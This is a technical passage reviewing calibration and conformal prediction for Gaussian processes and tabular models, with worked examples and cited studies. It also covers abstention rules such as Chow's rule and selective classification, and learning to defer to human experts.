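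*Multivariate conformal uncertainty propagation in multitask atomistic simulation* (2026) points out that, for a GP, this simply rescales its intervals. Variance scaling gives almost the same answer for the nine flats, 1.98 standard deviations each way. At 95%, variance scaling gives an interval of 3.0 standard deviations each way by assuming normal errors, whereas the conformal interval is infinite because a 95% guarantee needs at least 19 calibration cases.

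The guarantee holds even for a poor model, provided the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent draws from one source satisfy this. Under exchangeability, the new score is equally likely to take any rank among the $n+1$ scores, so it is one of the $k$ smallest with probability at least $k/(n+1)$, which is at least $1-\alpha$.

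The probability is an average over both possible calibration sets and new cases. For a single calibration set, the coverage follows a Beta distribution with parameters $k$ and $n+1-k$ if no scores tie. The standard deviation of the coverage is 12 percentage points with nine flats and an 80% target, and 0.7 percentage points with 1,024 cases and a 95% target.

### What an average guarantee allows

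The table uses the earlier equal mix of easy and hard cases, with error standard deviations of 1 and 3. It shows the conformal 90% intervals, given a very large calibration set, for three models that make the same predictions but output different standard deviations. The first two get the same intervals as Model A and the doubled Model B, respectively.

| Stated deviations (easy, hard) | Half-width, easy | Half-width, hard | Coverage, easy | Coverage, hard | Mean width |
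|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal (1, 1) | 3.8 | 3.8 | about 100% | 80% | 7.7 |
| Too small, in proportion (0.5, 1.5) | 1.6 | 4.9 | 90% | 90% | 6.6 |
| Reversed (3, 1) | 11.5 | 3.8 | about 100% | 80% | 15.4 |

All three models satisfy the coverage guarantee. The second model's intervals on easy cases are less than half as wide as the first model's, because its predicted deviations are proportional to its errors. The third model predicts the least uncertainty where its errors are largest. Conformal prediction still gives it 90% coverage overall, but its intervals are, on average, twice as wide as those of a model that assigns every case the same uncertainty.

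In general, no correction can guarantee much more than this. *CLEAR* (Azizi, Bodik and colleagues, 2025) notes that a method has to return infinitely wide intervals if it guarantees the right coverage at every input, for any data distribution, from a finite sample. How close the coverage comes to 90% for a particular kind of case depends on how well the model's stated deviation tracks its errors.

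### Correcting Gaussian processes

*Gaussian process interpolation with conformal prediction* (Pion and Vazquez, 2024) shows that GPs fitted by maximum likelihood often have poorly calibrated intervals, and that conformal methods correct these without making the predictions less accurate. More data may not correct the intervals. The follow-up, *Design-marginal calibration of Gaussian process predictive distributions* (Pion and Vazquez, 2025), cites a proof that when a GP uses a squared exponential kernel with its lengthscale set by the marginal likelihood, the coverage of its credible regions can shrink to zero for many true functions as the data grow.

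The two methods in the 2025 paper do not require held-out data. For each training point, they compute the GP's prediction from all the other points, then divide the error by the predicted standard deviation. The first method ranks these scaled errors to build a full predictive distribution, whose cumulative curve rises in steps. The second keeps the GP's mean and replaces the normal distribution with one that has adjustable width and tails. It also has an optional cautious setting, which makes the distribution wide enough with high posterior probability. On the Goldstein-Price test function with 150 observations, both methods improved calibration on new points without reducing accuracy.

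The exact guarantee for the first method fails if the kernel settings were chosen using the same data, as is usual. Pion and Vazquez suggest choosing the settings on a separate part of the data. Reusing the data matters much more for a deep kernel, because its network can fit every training label. The error at a left-out point would probably look far too small unless the network was retrained without that point.

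### Correcting tabular models

Park, Park and Chang apply conformal prediction to TabPFN v3 and TabICL v2 in *Conformal Prediction and Conditional Coverage for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026). Their score is the total probability the model gives to labels at least as likely as the true one. When the predicted distribution is normal, this score ranks cases in the same order as the absolute error divided by the standard deviation, so it produces the same intervals. When the predicted distribution has two peaks, the score can produce two separate intervals. On such data, the resulting sets were 15% to 57% shorter than those from two conformal methods that return a single interval.

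The main comparison gives both approaches 1,536 labels. The uncorrected model uses all of them as context, while the corrected one uses 512 as context and 1,024 for calibration. The table shows the results for predicting the citation index of academic journals with a 95% target, averaged over 200 runs.

| | TabPFN | TabPFN, corrected | TabICL | TabICL, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 91.5% | 94.8% | 92.9% | 94.9% |
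| Average coverage error across ten groups, points | 3.7 | 1.7 | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| Mean length of prediction set | 1.15 | 1.45 | 1.26 | 1.54 |

The correction works as intended. In a typical run, TabPFN's corrected coverage missed the target by 0.55 points, about what chance would produce with 1,024 calibration cases. The corrected sets are about a quarter longer, partly because the corrected model is given only a third of the labels as context. Coverage also didn't improve for all journals. When Park and colleagues divided them into ten groups, coverage moved closer to 95% in seven groups for TabPFN but only five for TabICL.

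In simulations with known answers, coverage can be measured at each input. After correction, its average distance from 95% fell in 14 of 18 combinations of model and task and rose in the other four. On one task, TabICL's overall coverage improved from 94.2% to 95.3%, but the average distance at individual inputs rose from 3.0 to 3.4 points. This can happen because a single threshold can't raise coverage at some inputs without also raising it at others that already had enough.

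For classifiers, conformal prediction returns a set of classes. A common version adds classes in order of probability until their total reaches a threshold from the calibration set. Zhang and colleagues found that with TabPFN and a 90% coverage target, these sets contained the true class 99.7% of the time but averaged 5.5 of the ten classes. TabPFN often gives nearly all its probability to the correct class, which pushes the threshold up to almost 1, so the method keeps adding unlikely classes in less certain cases. A randomized version, which sometimes leaves out the last class, lowered coverage to 91.4% and the average size to 1.39. The large sets came from the choice of score rather than a fault in TabPFN's probabilities.

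Neural processes are harder to correct in this way, because a new task may supply only ten labelled examples and the model needs them as context. *Few-shot Conformal Prediction with Auxiliary Tasks* (2021) describes a general method that learns from other tasks to predict the threshold from a few examples, then adjusts this prediction on a further set of calibration tasks. The guarantee holds only on average across tasks, so it doesn't protect a user whose task is unlike the others.

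### Calibrating the two kinds of uncertainty separately

Multiplying the uncertainty by a single constant can't correct a model that overestimates the noise and underestimates its epistemic uncertainty, the part due to lack of knowledge. Suppose the correct interval half-widths are 2 for familiar inputs and 6 for unfamiliar ones. The model's noise part is 4 for both, and its epistemic part is 0 for familiar inputs and 1 for unfamiliar ones. These add up to half-widths of 4 and 5, which no single factor can turn into 2 and 6. Halving the noise part and multiplying the epistemic part by 4 gives the correct half-widths.

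CLEAR fits two such constants. Its intervals extend from the prediction by

$$\gamma_1\times\text{aleatoric}(x)+\gamma_2\times\text{epistemic}(x).$$

For each candidate ratio $\gamma_2/\gamma_1$, the method finds the smallest $\gamma_1$ that gives the required coverage on held-out data, then picks the ratio with the best interval score. Azizi and colleagues tested it on 17 regression datasets at 95% coverage. They estimated the epistemic part from models trained on resampled data, and the aleatoric part from a model of the quantiles of the prediction errors.

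Intervals from ordinary quantile regression were 28.3% wider than CLEAR's, those from the epistemic part alone were 17.5% wider, and those from the aleatoric part alone were only 3% wider. So most of CLEAR's advantage in width over ordinary quantile regression came from modelling the errors instead of the labels, and the second constant added little. The second constant did more for the interval score, which was 9.4% worse without it.

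A test on house prices in Ames, Iowa, suggests that the constants reflect whether the uncertainty comes from missing inputs or from too little training data. With only two inputs per house, the calibrated epistemic part was 0.03 times the aleatoric part. With all the inputs but only a fifth of the training data, it was 250 times as large. The second figure is only a rough guide, because the chosen ratio was the largest in the search range. In addition, the main tests used the same data to choose the ratio and the coverage, so the strict conformal guarantee doesn't apply to them.

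CLEAR's tests didn't include GPs, although a GP represents both parts explicitly. In a GP with one noise variance for all inputs, the two constants would change how much wider the intervals are for unfamiliar inputs, but not how the inputs rank by interval width. If the noise varied between inputs, the ranking could change as well. With TabPFN, a user would need another source for the epistemic part, such as disagreement between separately trained networks.

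For classification, Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues (2026), in *JUCAL*, do the same with an ensemble of $M$ networks. If network $m$ gives logits $f_m$ and their average is $\bar f$, the corrected prediction is

$$\bar p=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\text{softmax}\left(\frac{(1-c_2)\bar f+c_2f_m}{c_1}\right).$$

The constant $c_1$ is a temperature, and $c_2$ stretches the disagreement between networks. Both are chosen to minimize the negative log likelihood on held-out data. Suppose two networks both give a logit difference of 2 between two classes in one case, but give differences of 3 and 1 in another. Their average probabilities for the favored class are 88% in the first case and 84% in the second. With $c_1=1$ and $c_2=3$, the first average stays at 88% but the second falls to 63%.

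The main tests used fine-tuned language models on six text classification tasks, each with the full training data and with a tenth of it. Compared with existing calibration methods, JUCAL lowered the negative log likelihood by up to 15% and the size of prediction sets by up to 20%. On most datasets, five networks with JUCAL did better than 50 with ordinary temperature scaling. JUCAL also improved the two measures of ranking, which matter for abstention, on most datasets, while temperature scaling of the averaged prediction had no effect on them. The second constant may not be responsible for all of that gain, since applying a temperature to each network before averaging also improved one of the two measures. Heiss and colleagues describe the work as preliminary. Its tests cover text and image classifiers, but an ensemble of PFNs like the one Hülskamp and colleagues trained would supply the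 inputs the formula needs.

### Does a correction survive a shift?

All these corrections assume that new cases resemble the held-out ones. In the image benchmark described earlier, the new cases did not resemble them, and conformal intervals contained the true value less often than intended.

Reweighting can restore the guarantee if only the distribution of inputs has changed. Weighted conformal prediction, which Tibshirani and colleagues introduced in 2019, gives each calibration case the weight $w(x)=p_{\text{new}}(x)/p_{\text{old}}(x)$, the input density after the shift divided by the density before it. The threshold $\hat q$ is the smallest score at which the calibration cases up to that score make up at least a fraction $1-\alpha$ of the total weight. The total includes the weight of the new case, whose score is treated as infinite.

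Suppose the three flats with the highest scores are suburban and the other six are central, and that suburban flats rise from a third of sales to two thirds. Each suburban flat then has weight 2 and each central one 0.5. For a new suburban flat, the total weight including its own is 11, so 80% coverage requires a weight of 8.8. The flats with scores up to 2.0 have a combined weight of only 7, so the threshold rises from 2.0 to 3.1. The uneven weights also make the nine calibration flats only about as informative as six equally weighted ones.

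The method needs the true density ratio, but in practice users estimate it, for instance by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. None of the old sales resemble farmhouses, so the true ratio would give an infinite interval, which correctly reflects the lack of data. If the estimate relies on features that don't distinguish farmhouses from flats, the ratio will look ordinary and the interval will be too narrow.

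Similar weights work for temperature scaling, but they have to be estimated again for every shift. Salvador, Voleti and colleagues (2021) avoid this in *Frustratingly Easy Uncertainty Estimation for Distribution Shift* by corrupting labelled images at several strengths and fitting a temperature to each set. For new, unlabelled images, they use the temperature from the set where the network's average confidence is closest to its average on the new images. They report better calibration than weighted methods on several kinds of shift. However, the method would not correct for a shift that makes the network less accurate without lowering its confidence.

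Weighting doesn't help when the relation between input and label changes. If identical flats sell for 15% less, every density ratio is 1 and the threshold stays the same, so the correction needs recent sales. The flat's 90% interval, £340,000–£460,000, is now centred £60,000 too high. With many recent sales, conformal prediction would restore 90% coverage by widening the interval to £293,000–£507,000, still centred on the old prediction. Quantile recalibration with the same sales would shift the interval to £280,000–£400,000 without widening it.

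## When should a model abstain, and how well does its uncertainty decide?

A corrected interval shows how far off a prediction might be, but not whether that error is large enough to justify abstaining. That depends on how bad a wrong answer is compared with no answer. C. K. Chow found the best rule for when a classifier should abstain in 1970.

### Chow's rule

Suppose a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing and abstaining costs $c$. If the model's answer is right with probability $p$, the expected cost of answering is $1-p$. Answering is at least as good as abstaining when

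$$1-p\le c,\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p\ge 1-c.$$

If abstaining is a tenth as bad as an error, the model should answer only when it is at least 90% likely to be right. With two classes, the more likely class always has a probability of at least 50%, so the model should never abstain if abstaining is more than half as bad as an error.

Chow's result assumes that the true probabilities are known, as Ruggieri and Pugnana (2025) point out in *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don’t Know*, a survey of abstention methods. In practice, the rule has to use the model's estimates. Suppose $c=0.1$, and a model assigns its answers a probability of 0.95 on a group of cases but is right on only 80% of them. Under the rule it answers, with an expected loss of 0.2 per case, although abstaining would have limited the loss to 0.1. Underconfidence also increases the loss. If a model assigns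 0.85 to answers that are right 95% of the time, it abstains and loses 0.1 per case, when the expected loss from answering is 0.05.

This is the main argument for calibration, although a wrong probability does harm only if it puts the case on the wrong side of the threshold. Stating 0.99 when the true probability is 0.92 does not change the decision here.

Calibration alone doesn't make abstention useful. Suppose answers are certain to be right in half of all cases and have a 60% chance of being right in the other half. A model that assigns 80% confidence to every answer is calibrated, but with $c=0.1$ it abstains on every case, for a loss of 0.1 per case. A model that separates the two halves answers the first with no loss and abstains on the second, which halves the average loss to 0.05.

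### The rule for regression

In regression, the cost of answering is usually the squared error. Its expected value at an input $x$, for a prediction $\hat f(x)$, is

$$g(x)=\mathbb{E}\left[(y-\hat f(x))^2\mid x\right]=\text{Var}(y\mid x)+\left(\hat f(x)-\mathbb{E}[y\mid x]\right)^2,$$

and the best rule is to answer only when $g(x)\le c$. A Gaussian process (GP) supplies its own estimate of $g$, the posterior variance plus the noise variance. If a user would accept a typical error of up to £40,000 in a house price, then $c$ is the square of that. The flat priced at £400,000, with a standard deviation of about £36,500, gets an answer.

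*Calibrating Conditional Risk* (Vasilyev, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates $g$ by training a second model to predict the first model's squared errors on data the first has not seen. An error in the estimate $\hat g$ changes the decision only when $\hat g$ and $g$ lie on opposite sides of $c$. The resulting loss is $|g-c|$, which can't exceed $|\hat g-g|$. So the average loss from bad decisions is at most the average error of the estimate.

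The test covered eight public datasets, with four abstention costs for each. The table shows the average cost per case on one dataset, Energy.

| Model that predicts | Model that estimates the squared error | Average error of the estimate | $c=0.2$ | $c=0.5$ | $c=1$ | $c=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | Linear regression | 6.74 | 0.44 | 0.69 | 1.06 | 1.65 |
| Neural network | Random forest | 2.21 | 0.20 | 0.46 | 0.80 | 1.32 |
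| Random forest | Linear regression | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| Random forest | Random forest | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.32 |

Two policies that need no uncertainty estimate serve as baselines. Never answering gives a loss of $c$, and always answering gives a loss equal to the mean squared error, which is 7.54 for the neural network and 0.32 for the random forest. With the poor estimates in the first row, the system does worse than never answering at the three lower values of $c$. Better estimates reduce the neural network's loss at $c=2$ to 1.32, well below both baselines. For the random forest, abstention helps only when $c$ is small, because the predictions are already good.

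Across all eight datasets, the neural network with random forest estimates matched or beat one existing method in 30 of 32 settings and another in 27. But some of these settings barely test the quality of the estimates. On the dataset of concrete strengths, the system's average loss equals the abstention penalty $c$ at all four levels, so it presumably abstained on nearly everything. That is sensible when the best mean squared error is 33 and the penalty is at most 2.

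Vasilyev and colleagues estimated classifiers' expected loss from their class probabilities and found that temperature scaling made the estimates worse. In one comparison on CIFAR-10 images, it raised the average error from 0.28 to 1.71. They suggest that the correction suits the images as a group but distorts the probabilities of individual ones. A badly fitted temperature may also be part of the explanation, because the classifier's average loss was 1.30, so estimating zero for every image would have been more accurate than using the scaled estimates.

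### Setting a threshold without a cost

Many users can't assign a numerical penalty to abstaining. Ruggieri and Pugnana describe two alternatives. The user can set a maximum error rate and have the model answer as many cases as possible within it, or set a minimum fraction of cases to answer and have the model minimize the error rate.

The risk-coverage curve plots a model's error rate on the cases it answers against its coverage, the fraction of cases it answers. Abstaining more often lowers coverage but doesn't always lower the error rate. Suppose a model makes ten predictions and, ranked from most to least confident, the fifth, ninth and tenth are wrong. The error rate is 30% if the model answers all ten and 12.5% if it answers only the top eight. It rises to 20% if the model answers only the top five, because the fifth-ranked mistake is then one of five answers instead of one of eight.

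Choosing a threshold directly from this curve is risky, because a low error rate on held-out cases may be luck. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) choose the threshold using a bound on the true error rate.

1. Choose a maximum error rate and an acceptable probability $\delta$ of exceeding it, and set aside $m$ labelled cases.
2. Try a threshold on the model's confidence. Count the $n$ held-out cases that the model would answer and the $k$ it would get wrong.
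3. Find the error rate $b$ at which $k$ or fewer mistakes would be very unlikely:
$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{n}{j}b^j(1-b)^{n-j}=\frac{\delta}{\lceil\log_2 m\rceil}.$$
4. If $b$ is above the maximum, raise the threshold. Otherwise lower it, so that the model answers more. Repeat, halving the search range each time.

The search takes about $\log_2 m$ steps, and the division in step 3 accounts for trying that many thresholds on the same data. With 1,000 held-out cases and $\delta=5\%$, the search takes ten steps. If the model answers 600 cases and gets six wrong, the observed error rate is 1% and the bound is 2.6%. The bound would be 2.0% for a single threshold fixed in advance.

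This method works with any confidence score, calibrated or not. If the score ranks cases badly, the model has to abstain more often to meet the target. Like conformal prediction, the method assumes that new cases come from the same source as the held-out ones, and its bound applies to the average over all answered cases.

### Why only the ranking matters at a fixed answered fraction

At an answered fraction of 80%, a model answers the 80% of cases with the lowest uncertainty. Any correction that preserves the order of the cases, such as variance scaling, therefore leaves the risk-coverage curve unchanged. This is why Model B was useful for abstention despite its poor interval coverage.

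Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, tested this on the CIFAR-100 image dataset with networks of three sizes. Temperature scaling improved calibration but left abstention performance largely unchanged. Ensembles of five networks improved abstention the most, because averaging their predictions changes how the cases are ranked by confidence.

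Temperature scaling can change how cases rank by confidence when there are more than two classes. Rabanser and Papernot give an example in which one input has logits of $-2$, $-3$ and $-3$, and another has $0$, $-0.1$ and $-3$. At a temperature of 1 the top probabilities are 0.576 and 0.512, so the model is more confident about the first input. At a temperature of 3 they are 0.411 and 0.428, and the order reverses. Rabanser and Papernot don't expect much benefit from temperature scaling because such swaps are rare. Corrections that round confidence to a few values can do harm because they leave cases with the same rounded value in random order.

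Calibration still matters if a user wants to apply a penalty directly, especially if the penalty differs from case to case. It also matters when there are too few labels to choose a threshold, as often happens when a neural process or prior-fitted network (PFN) is used on a new task. A threshold from earlier tasks will work on the new one only if a given stated uncertainty corresponds to the same error rate in both.

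### An error budget for abstention

If a model could put all its right answers before its wrong ones, it would make no mistakes until it ran out of right answers. For a model with overall accuracy $a$ and answered fraction $\phi$, the best possible accuracy on the answered cases is therefore

$$\overline{\text{acc}}(\phi)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \phi\le a,\\ a/\phi & \text{if } \phi>a.\end{cases}$$

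Rabanser and Papernot divide the gap between this ideal and a model's actual accuracy into five parts.

| Part of the gap | Source | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes noise | The input doesn't determine the label | Nothing, for the same inputs; repeated labels help to measure it |
| Approximation error | The model predicts worse than the best possible classifier | A better or larger model |
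| Ranking error | The model answers the wrong cases | A score that reorders cases, such as an ensemble's |
| Statistical error | The evaluation data are limited | More held-out data |
| Residual error | Training was imperfect or the data have changed | Better training, methods for distribution shift |

Suppose a model is right on 95% of easy cases and 65% of hard ones, with equal numbers of each, and it abstains on half of all cases. Its accuracy across all cases is 80%, so ranking every correct answer above every wrong one would give 100% accuracy on the half it answers. Answering only the easy cases would give 95%. If only four fifths of the answered cases are easy, accuracy is 89%, which is 11 points below perfect. Of those, 6 points come from ranking some hard cases above easy ones. The other 5 would remain even with the best ranking by probability, because nobody can tell in advance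 which easy cases the model will get wrong.

The five parts are more useful as a checklist than as an exact breakdown of the gap. The paper presents them as an upper bound on the gap, but the bound can fail under its formal definition of approximation error. Suppose class 1 has a probability of 0.4 for every input and the model always predicts class 1. At an answered fraction of 0.4, the ideal accuracy is 100% and the actual accuracy is 40%, so the gap is 0.6. The Bayes noise is 0.4, and the approximation and ranking errors are both zero as defined. Defining approximation error as the excess over the best classifier's error rate makes the bound hold, but then some of the effect of bad ranking is counted twice.

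Experiments with two sizes of Gemma 3, a Google language model, support the general picture. The models answered multiple-choice questions from a test called MMLU. The gap, averaged over all fractions of questions answered, was 0.107 for the smaller model and 0.082 for the larger. For the smaller model, it was 0.018 on the easiest quarter of the questions and 0.316 on the noisiest quarter. Rabanser and Papernot attribute this difference to Bayes noise, but they identified noisy questions by how well people and language models agreed on them, so some of those questions may have been hard rather than noisy.

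They also describe a practical test for ranking error, which trains a small network to predict the main model's mistakes from its last features. If the small network predicts them better than the main model's confidence does, the features contain information missing from the confidence score. On CIFAR-100, the small network predicted mistakes clearly better than a single network's confidence, with or without temperature scaling, but barely better than an ensemble's.

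### Ambiguous cases and unfamiliar cases

A model may be likely to err on a case because it is ambiguous or because it is unfamiliar. For a model trained on flats to predict sale prices, a flat is ambiguous if similar ones sold for very different amounts, and a farmhouse is unfamiliar. Ruggieri and Pugnana call abstaining on ambiguous cases ambiguity rejection and abstaining on unfamiliar ones novelty rejection. One of their examples of novelty rejection is a medical model that abstains on patients younger than those it was trained on. Aleatoric uncertainty helps decide when to abstain for ambiguity, and epistemic uncertainty helps decide when to abstain for novelty.

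The decision to abstain depends only on the total expected error, so a case with a noise variance of 9 and an epistemic variance of 1 is as bad as one with the figures reversed. The split between them matters when choosing how to reduce the error. More labelled examples will help with farmhouses, but flats whose prices vary for reasons missing from the data need better inputs instead.

A standard GP for regression can't do ambiguity rejection, because its single noise variance doesn't affect how cases rank by uncertainty. A PFN can abstain on both ambiguous and novel cases, but the user can't tell from its output which kind a case is. Classifiers with a GP output layer, such as SNGP, also respond to both kinds.

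In practice the labels are easy to mix up. Butt, Romanelli and de Guzman (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty-Aware Defect Detection for Quality Control in Medical Device Manufacturing*, describe their method as abstention on epistemic uncertainty. They add an "abstain" output to a classifier with $C$ classes and train it to maximize

$$\log\left(k\,\hat p_y+\hat p_{\text{abstain}}\right),$$

where $y$ is the true class and $k$ is a constant between 1 and $C$. Suppose there are three classes and $k=2$. If the classes are equally likely, spreading the probability evenly over them scores $\log\frac{2}{3}=-0.41$, while abstaining scores 0. If one class is certain, choosing it scores 0.69. The objective therefore rewards abstention where the classes overlap, which is ambiguity. In their two-dimensional example, the rejected points do lie along the boundaries between classes. An unfamiliar device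 far from any boundary could still get a confident answer.

### How many errors does abstention remove?

Butt and colleagues applied the method to 266,170 medical device reports from a US Food and Drug Administration database. Abstaining on 10% of them cut the error rate on the rest by 48%. When the model abstained on about 30%, almost all of its remaining predictions were correct.

Results were much weaker for predictions of whether a student will answer the next maths question correctly. Mitton, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing When to Defer*, tested three networks on data from a teaching platform. They measured uncertainty as the variance of predictions under Monte Carlo dropout. Abstaining on the most uncertain 20% of predictions raised accuracy by 2.3 to 3.0 percentage points. The error rate on the abstained cases was 1.45 to 1.60 times the rate on the others.

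Neither test used a function-space model. The closest equivalent for a deep kernel is the infant health experiment with DUE. The table compares all three by the share of total error that fell among the abstained cases. If a model abstained at random, this share would equal the fraction of cases it abstained on.

| Test | Uncertainty | Cases abstained on | Fall in error on the rest | Share of all error caught |
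|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths answers (Mitton and colleagues) | Dropout variance | 20% | 8–11% | 27–29% |
| Device reports (Butt and colleagues) | "Abstain" output | 10% | 48% | 53% |
| Infant health (van Amersfoort and colleagues) | Deep kernel variance | 10% | 72% (squared error) | 75% |

The deep kernel's impressive figure is for squared error, most of which can come from a few very large errors. Catching those is easier than catching the same share of wrong classifications. All three tests also used new cases similar to the training data. In the real-image tests with shifted data described earlier, abstention hardly improved interval coverage.

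The abstention method of Mitton and colleagues catches 27% to 29% of errors, when chance would catch 20%, so their description of it as highly targeted is too strong. Much of the remaining error probably comes from ambiguity, since students guess and make slips. The dropout variance improved the AUROC about five times as much as a standard statistical model of student ability and question difficulty did. But Mitton and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare it with an ensemble or with the network's own temperature-scaled probabilities. The variance also reflects ambiguity as well as epistemic uncertainty, because the same small disagreement in the logits moves a probability near 50% about five times as far as one near 95%.

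The calibration results for PFNs are encouraging for applying Chow's rule directly. If TabPFN's probabilities are right, a user who knows the penalty for abstaining can set the threshold without further labels. How many errors the rule removes still depends on how well those probabilities rank correct predictions above wrong ones.

### When the prediction is itself a probability

Chow's rule assumes that the user wants a class, but a doctor often wants a risk estimate. If a patient has a 30% chance of developing lung cancer, "no cancer" is 70% likely to be right, and with $c=0.1$ the rule abstains. But an accurate estimate of 30% could change the patient's care. The simple form of the rule also treats a missed cancer and a false alarm as equally bad.

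*Calibrated Selective Classification* (Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay, 2022) proposes abstaining where the model's predicted probability is unreliable. The aim is for a fraction $\alpha$ of the answered cases with a stated risk of $\alpha$ to have the outcome. This is possible when miscalibration can be predicted from some feature of the input. For example, if the stated risks are accurate for scans from one type of machine but 10 points too low for scans from another, answering only on the first type gives perfect calibration.

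One method leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small network to choose which cases the model answers. The network's inputs include the model's confidence and several measures of how unusual the case is. To prepare for distribution shift, the network is trained on altered versions of the data, such as rotated images, and then tested on kinds of corruption it hasn't seen. Across the tests, calibration error, averaged over all fractions of cases answered, was 18% to 25% lower than with simpler rules, such as abstaining on the least confident cases. Some rules that rejected unusual cases left the remaining predictions worse calibrated than if the model had answered everything, so unfamiliar cases are not always the ones with unreliable probabilities.

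The training loss reflects ambiguity as well as miscalibration. It uses the distance between each stated probability and the actual outcome, 0 or 1, which is large for any prediction near 50%, even a calibrated one. Training therefore also pushes the network somewhat toward avoiding ambiguous cases.

In the lung cancer test, the choice of abstention rule affected which patients received predictions. The model predicts from a scan whether a patient will develop lung cancer within six years, and Fisch and colleagues tested it on 1,337 scans from a hospital that had supplied no training data. When the model abstained on its least confident cases, the patients who still received predictions were mainly those with a predicted risk near zero. It gave no prediction for a disproportionate number of the patients who developed cancer, who needed one most. Selecting cases to improve the calibration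 of the remaining predictions reduced this imbalance.

### Gaps between groups

Jones and colleagues (2021), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, found that abstention can raise overall accuracy while widening existing accuracy gaps between groups of people, and can even lower accuracy in some groups. This happens when a model is confident in its mistakes on one group.

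| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when answering everyone | 90% | 70% | 80% |
| Mistakes among the 20 abstained on | 9 of 10 | 3 of 30 | 12 of 40 |
| Accuracy on the other 80 | 99% | 66% | 82.5% |

Overall accuracy rises by 2.5 points, but the gap between the groups grows from 20 points to about 33. In Group 2, accuracy falls because the model would have been right about most of the people it abstains on.

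Both groups in this example have the same abstention rate, so equal rates don't rule the problem out. Mitton and colleagues judged their method fair across levels of student ability because it abstained on 16% to 23% of predictions at every level, and least often for the weakest students. This shows that the model wasn't simply passing weak students to a teacher. Testing whether abstention widened the accuracy gaps between levels would require comparing accuracy at each level before and after abstaining.

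## When should a system hand a case to a person, and what has happened where this was tried?

When a model abstains, a person usually has to decide the case, and people make more mistakes on some cases than on others. Whether to defer therefore depends on both the model's chance of being right and the person's. Chow's rule doesn't account for differences in the person's accuracy, because it assigns the same penalty to every abstention.

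### The deferral rule

Let a wrong answer cost 1, from either party, and let asking the person cost $c$. For a case $x$, write $p(x)$ for the probability that the model is right and $h(x)$ for the probability that the person is. Answering has an expected cost of $1-p(x)$ and handing over has an expected cost of $1-h(x)+c$, so the system should hand over when

$$h(x)-c\ge p(x).$$

In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) prove that this rule is optimal when there is no penalty for asking the expert, and note that a penalty is easy to add.

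Suppose the model is right with probability 0.85 and the expert with probability 0.95. Handing cases to the expert prevents one error per ten cases on average, so it is worthwhile if the expert charges less than a tenth of what an error costs. If an error costs £1,000 and the expert charges £60, handing over saves £40 per case on average. If the expert charges £150, the model should answer. If the expert is right with probability only 0.70, the model should answer even if the expert works for free. The model's uncertainty is the same in all these examples, so even a perfect estimate of it isn't enough to decide whether to hand over a case.

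Ranking cases by the model's uncertainty can also put them in the wrong order. Suppose a doctor has time for only one of two scans. On the first, which is blurred, the model is right with probability 0.55 and the doctor with probability 0.58. On the second, which shows a rare condition, the model is right with probability 0.75 and the doctor with probability 0.98. The ranking sends the doctor the blurred scan, which raises the chance of a correct reading by 3 percentage points, while sending the second scan would raise it by 23.

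The split between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty matters for handing over cases in a way that it doesn't for abstention. Handing over a case helps a lot when the model lacks examples of a kind of case that the person knows well, but it helps little when the label is noisy, because the person will often be wrong too. The split is only a rough guide, because what looks like noise to the model may be predictable to a person with more information, such as an estate agent who has been inside the flat.

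For numerical predictions, the same comparison works with the expected squared errors of the model and the expert. The method of Vasilyev and colleagues estimates the model's error, but the user still needs an estimate of the expert's.

### Learning to defer

Learning to defer is the problem of estimating both sides from data. Each training example needs an input, the true label and the expert's decision. Mozannar and Sontag give a classifier with $K$ classes one extra output, for deferral, and convert all $K+1$ outputs into probabilities $q_1,\dots,q_K,q_{\text{defer}}$ that add up to 1. For an example with label $y$, the training loss is

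$$-\log q_y-\mathbb{1}[\text{expert right}]\,\log q_{\text{defer}}.$$

The first term rewards probability on the true class. The second rewards probability on deferral, but only where the expert was right. If class $k$ has true probability $\eta_k(x)$, the loss is lowest on average at

$$q_k=\frac{\eta_k(x)}{1+h(x)},\qquad q_{\text{defer}}=\frac{h(x)}{1+h(x)}.$$

The system defers when $q_{\text{defer}}$ is at least as large as every class output. Since all the outputs have the same denominator, this happens exactly when $h(x)$ is at least as large as the top class probability. In the example, an expert with $h(x) = 0.95$ gives a deferral output of 0.487 against 0.436 for the top class, so the system defers. An expert with $h(x) = 0.70$ gives 0.412 against 0.500, so the system answers.

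An alternative to joint training is to train one model to classify and another to predict when the expert is right, then compare their confidence. Mozannar and Sontag found that joint training worked better when data were scarce. With 2,000 training images from CIFAR-10 and a simulated expert who knew five of the ten classes perfectly, the model and expert together reached 70.1% accuracy with joint training, against 62.3% with separate training.

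In another test, Mozannar and Sontag simulated an average crowdworker by drawing from real human labels, about fifty for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. This simulated worker was right 95.2% of the time. The system had the worker's decisions for only 5,000 images, so one version trained a network to predict the worker's mistakes and used its predictions for the 50,000 training images.

| Method | Accuracy, model and worker together | Answered fraction | Model's accuracy on the cases it answers |
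|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training with filled-in decisions | 96.3% | 52% | 99.2% |
| Ordinary joint training, then fine-tuning on the 5,000 images | 96.0% | 61% | 98.1% |
| Separate confidence scores | 95.1% | 79% | 96.1% |

The first method beats the worker alone by about a percentage point while sending the worker only half of the images. Compared with the third method, it sends 28 more images per hundred and prevents 1.2 more errors, or one error for every 23 extra referrals. The third method is the better choice if a referral is more than about 4% as bad as an error. All three methods were trained with no penalty for referrals.

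The figures also imply that the worker was right on about 93% of the images the first method handed over, and on about 91% of those from the third. Both are below the worker's average of 95.2%, so the images that were hard for the model tended to be hard for people too.

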